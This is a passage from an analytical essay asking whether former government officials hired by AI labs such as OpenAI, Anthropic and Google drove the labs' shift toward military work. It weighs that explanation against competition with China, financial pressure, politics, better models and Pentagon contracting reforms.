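Google's earlier history is a better test, because it had a prominent tie then and still moved away from military work. Eric Schmidt, its former chief executive, chaired the Defense Innovation Board and spoke before Congress in 2018 in praise of the Pentagon's faster ways of buying technology, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026). Yet that year Google gave up Project Maven and made its weapons pledge. Schmidt no longer ran the company, so his views may have had little influence there, and the protests of thousands of employees evidently had more.

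Sophia Goodfriend, an anthropologist who studies military AI, told Computer Weekly that leaked correspondence from 2018 showed Google's executives treating military AI as a "PR liability." She thought the industry had since begun to present such work as a test of patriotism, and that employees largely accepted it.

She may have overstated how far employees had changed their minds. Vanessa Moran, who quit Google in August 2025, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the turn toward military work had made her "despondent." During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, nearly 1,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the use of their models for mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Google still signed an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks that spring. Its executives seem to have become less afraid of their staff's continuing objections, a change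 that did not require any former official to join the company.

Palantir sold to the government from the start, so it never made a turn to defense work. It started in 2003 and received about $2 million in early funding from In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the US intelligence agencies. Alex Karp and Peter Thiel, two of its founders, thought that their peers in Silicon Valley cared too much about consumer apps and too little about defending democracy. Their convictions explain the company's choice of customers well enough without reference to any later appointment.

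Good connections did not always lead to defense work. Palantir had intelligence backers but still had to sue the government in 2016 to win an Army contract. Thiel was also a founding donor to OpenAI, as Poulson mentions, yet OpenAI banned military use for years.

Palantir probably did more than former officials to change other companies. It gave Anthropic a way into classified work, and Sankar recruited the first members of Detachment 201. Its success also gave other technology companies an example to follow. Its revenue from defense contracts grew by an average of 50 percent a year over the past decade, according to a Brennan Center analysis that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites.

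### What the dates leave out

Mulligan joined OpenAI about a month after the ban ended. Companies seldom hire a senior official in a month, so OpenAI was probably already recruiting for her job while its rules still forbade military use. Her hiring and the new policy may have come from the same decision in late 2023. In that case, the order of the two dates means little, because OpenAI could edit its policy page faster than it could hire someone.

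Talks also begin long before anyone announces a result. If Poulson is right that Anthropic had worked with the CIA since late 2023, the work began about half a year before the company disclosed exceptions for intelligence agencies. According to Computer Weekly, Brynt Parmeter, the Pentagon's talent chief, met Sankar at a conference in early 2024, more than a year before Sankar took his oath as a reserve officer. An executive may therefore be in close touch with the Pentagon well before he has a tie that outsiders can date.

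Informal advice is even harder to trace. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former adviser on AI, advised Anthropic from outside the company, and other former officials may have advised AI labs without anyone reporting it. A former official who regularly has dinner with a chief executive could influence a company more than a director who attends four board meetings a year.

Companies also hire for work they already plan to do. In the research on ordinary contractors, most of the rise in contracts around an official's appointment came before the official arrived. A timeline that starts with the appointment can hide this. Rogelberg listed Nakasone's appointment, then the Anduril partnership, then Dan Driscoll's hiring, an order that suggests a general brought in business. If the list starts with the end of the military ban in January 2024, Nakasone's appointment looks more like a result of the new policy.

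These gaps make it impossible to rule out that former officials influenced the labs early and privately. They equally weaken any claim that an official brought in a contract if the only evidence is that he arrived before it. Learning more would require evidence from the people who made the decisions.

### Who urged the changes?

OpenAI has explained its January 2024 rewrite in more detail than any other lab has for a comparable change, though it added to its explanation as reporters asked more questions. Spokesman Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. He mentioned national security projects only in a later email.

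OpenAI told The Washington Times (2024) more directly that its old policies had left unclear whether its work with DARPA counted as forbidden military use. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), citing the Davos interview with Makanju, reported that the work was for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and that OpenAI had also held initial talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. In the part of the interview that OODA Loop carried, Makanju said that many people had thought the old "blanket prohibition" ruled out such projects.

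DARPA announced its challenge in 2023, so OpenAI probably agreed to help while the ban was still in force. If so, the company took on a military project first and then changed its policy to allow it. This supports the view that leaders decided to do the work before they hired people to manage it. It leaves open whether the ties influenced the decision to join the DARPA project, since OpenAI has not said who made that decision or why.

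OpenAI's explanation is also incomplete. The company could have kept the ban and added exceptions for defensive cybersecurity and veterans' health. Instead it dropped the whole ban, which suggests it already wanted room for other military work.

Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, argues in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the labs keep these policies vague to preserve their leaders' "optionality." Colleagues often asked her for feedback on OpenAI's policies. The company prohibited all military use when she joined in 2021, and she found few specifics in the wording that replaced the ban in 2024.

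If she is right, the main influence came from the company's leaders, who wanted to keep their choices open. But she doesn't name anyone who asked for the 2024 change, and she says she drew only on public reporting. Her essay is therefore better evidence of how the policies worked than of who wanted them.

*How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept the military's use of ChatGPT for "all lawful uses." Some employees favored it because they didn't want to give an advantage to Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI. The article doesn't mention any former officials in its account of the deliberations.

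Mulligan's role in the agreement for classified systems later that month is clearer. According to Fortune (2026), she told X users that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" wording but had required the contract to define the laws limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons. She argued that this would protect the company's limits if the law later changed. A former official was negotiating the terms of an agreement the company wanted, as one would expect if its leaders made the decision and then used their new staff to carry it out. Nothing in her account suggests that she had persuaded OpenAI to want the agreement.

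The Pentagon itself also asked for looser terms. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The document called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates," meaning they would seldom turn down a request. OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the clause. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, told The Intercept within hours to disregard the confirmation, and said days later that the document was not the final version. Neither OpenAI nor the government gave the final text to The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright.

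If OpenAI's account is correct, the company refused a clause that the military wanted while former officials led its national security work. They may have helped reject it, since Mulligan negotiates such terms. Former officials don't always argue for what their old employer wants, and someone who knows the Pentagon may be better at telling which demands it will drop.

Less is known about how Anthropic made its early decisions. When it started offering Claude to intelligence agencies through Palantir in November 2024, its head of sales and partnerships, Kate Earle Jensen, explained to The Washington Times (2024) how the models would help officials process large amounts of data. Her role suggests an ordinary commercial deal, but companies often let a sales executive speak for a product that others wanted. The correspondence from the 2026 court case is mostly about how far Anthropic would go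 in its military work, and does not show who first wanted the company to do that work.

No public account from the labs describes a former official persuading reluctant leaders to accept military work. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the ties caused the turn, because companies seldom publish their internal arguments. Emails or board minutes from late 2023 would be much better evidence than anything now available.

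### China, money and politics

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their rules between January 2024 and February 2025, though they had quite different ties to the security agencies at the time. Shared pressure would explain this better than four separate sets of officials happening to get the rules changed at about the same time.

Executives who took part in the change mostly describe it as a response to danger. Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, said of his Army commission, "10 years ago, this probably would have gotten me cancelled," and thought it much better that people now saw the work as important. Sankar wrote that technologists were recognizing threats to freedom as serious as any in the 20th century. Computer Weekly quotes both men. OpenAI said it made its 2026 agreement because adversaries were building AI into their own forces. Sam Altman considered it important for companies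 to work with the military within legal protections and a few firm limits, according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026).

None of these executives credits a former official with changing his mind. They also have good reason to say that patriotism, rather than money, led them to defense work, and Weil and Sankar were defending their own commissions as reserve officers.

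China's rise alone can't explain the timing. By 2015, when Defense Secretary Ashton Carter went to Stanford to ask Silicon Valley for help, the Pentagon already wanted AI to offset Chinese and Russian advances. Yet Google retreated from military work three years later, while the rivalry continued. The political theorist Elke Schwarz told Computer Weekly that industry attitudes changed with the war in Ukraine because investors could present weapons as a way to defend democracy. The war fits the dates better, but OpenAI kept its ban on military use for nearly two years after the Russian invasion.

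Some scholars doubt that talk of a race with China is sincere. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that companies and politicians use it to avoid safety rules, and cites OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030." His subject is regulation, but the objection also applies to defense contracts, since the same argument makes them sound like a duty. A lab's leaders could both believe in the threat and profit from it, and the argument's convenience doesn't show that it is false.

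The case that money caused the turn to defense work is strongest at OpenAI, which was spending far more than it earned. Jacobin's *OpenAI Is Bleeding Cash. Its Solution?* describes the company's military work as an attempt to cover its losses, and Burke makes the same argument. When the ban ended, Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower rule could open a lucrative market. Erica Brescia, an investor at Redpoint Ventures, told Fortune (2024) that Pentagon contracts were worth large sums every year and offered long-term opportunities for growth.

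But the first awards were far too small to cover OpenAI's shortfall, and Google and Meta also turned to defense even though they were highly profitable. Future revenue is a more believable motive. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted more than $5.8 billion that the Pentagon had earmarked in the last fiscal year for work with nine AI companies. The Bulletin selected companies that had recently received awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in one that had. The figure therefore covers much more than frontier models, but it gives an idea of the spending a lab might hope to get a share of.

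Brescia also mentioned the "changing political landscape." Donald Trump's return probably encouraged Google's change in February 2025 and made it easier for executives to wear uniforms in public. But it can't have started the turn to defense work, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both changed their rules by mid-2024, under President Biden, whose administration also wanted such work. OpenAI published its approach to national security in October 2024, on the day the White House issued a memorandum on the subject, and wrote that the new framework could allow more of this work.

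The models also became useful, a cause that deserves more attention than it usually gets. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI gave up very little by banning military use, because the Pentagon had few reasons to want its products. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, said that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. But the department had already found more than 180 possible uses for generative AI, The Washington Times reported. OpenAI dropped the ban about two months later. The greater reliability that Anthropic's insider mentioned in 2025 is part of the same trend. Even without a rivalry with China, better models would have brought the labs military customers and a need for people who understood those customers.

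The Pentagon had also spent years making itself easier to sell to. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies before the labs changed their rules. They considered the Pentagon an attractive customer, although its contract rules were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. Bowne is a military lawyer, and companies willing to answer his questions may have been friendlier to the military than most. His sample also covered AI companies of every size, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's or Anthropic's leaders thought. Even so, his results suggest that many AI companies were waiting for better terms and did not need anyone to change their minds.

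The Pentagon offered such terms in the flexible agreements that the labs later signed. Carter's outreach office in Silicon Valley had relied heavily on these agreements from 2016, after Congress widened their use. Sasha Baker had worked for Carter before she joined OpenAI. The effort to win over Silicon Valley produced both a simpler way to buy from labs and officials who believed in buying from them. If a lab signed such an agreement and hired such an official, both decisions may have been responses to the same Pentagon policy.

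### Did former officials lead to looser rules?

OpenAI provides the best evidence that hires and policies strengthened each other. The company lifted its ban, hired Mulligan and Baker, and then made agreements with Anduril and the Pentagon. It later hired Joseph Larson and signed the larger agreement of 2026. By the time Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, arrived that November, OpenAI had a defense business big enough to interest him.

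Gwanhoo Lee, who saw Driscoll's hiring as part of a trend, also told Rogelberg that OpenAI was responding to strong demand for AI in defense. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues more broadly that money and relationships helped technology companies return to the Pentagon. The nine companies it studied increased their defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. Sankar told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the Pentagon should become more comfortable with flexible agreements, and in 2025 Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software. On this view, companies influenced the Pentagon at least as much as former officials influenced the companies.

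But alternating steps are weak evidence for this explanation, because almost any growing business would show them. A lab that wins more defense work needs more people who understand defense, just as a lab that sells to hospitals needs people who understand medicine. A stricter test is whether the labs with the most former officials ended up with the loosest rules.

As far as anyone can tell, the ties did not cause the turn to defense work. Google and xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" clause before OpenAI did and removed some restrictions built into their models, according to Albergotti. OpenAI, which has the most former Biden officials by the Revolving Door Project's count, deliberated for months and at first offered the military the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with its standard safeguards. Anthropic, which has the second most, refused the clause.

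This comparison is incomplete because the Revolving Door Project doesn't profile Google or xAI, which may have had more former officials than outsiders know. xAI is an especially poor test because Musk worked in the Trump administration in 2025. But former officials probably weren't the main reason companies loosened their rules, since Anthropic had recruited so many of them and still held out longest.

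The officials seem to have influenced how much defense work a lab did more than the limits it placed on that work. Once a lab allowed defense work, they knew how to secure agreements, and the agreements gave the lab a reason to hire more of them. Competition between the labs probably did more to loosen the limits. After Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's wording, any lab that refused it risked losing the work to them, however many former officials it employed.
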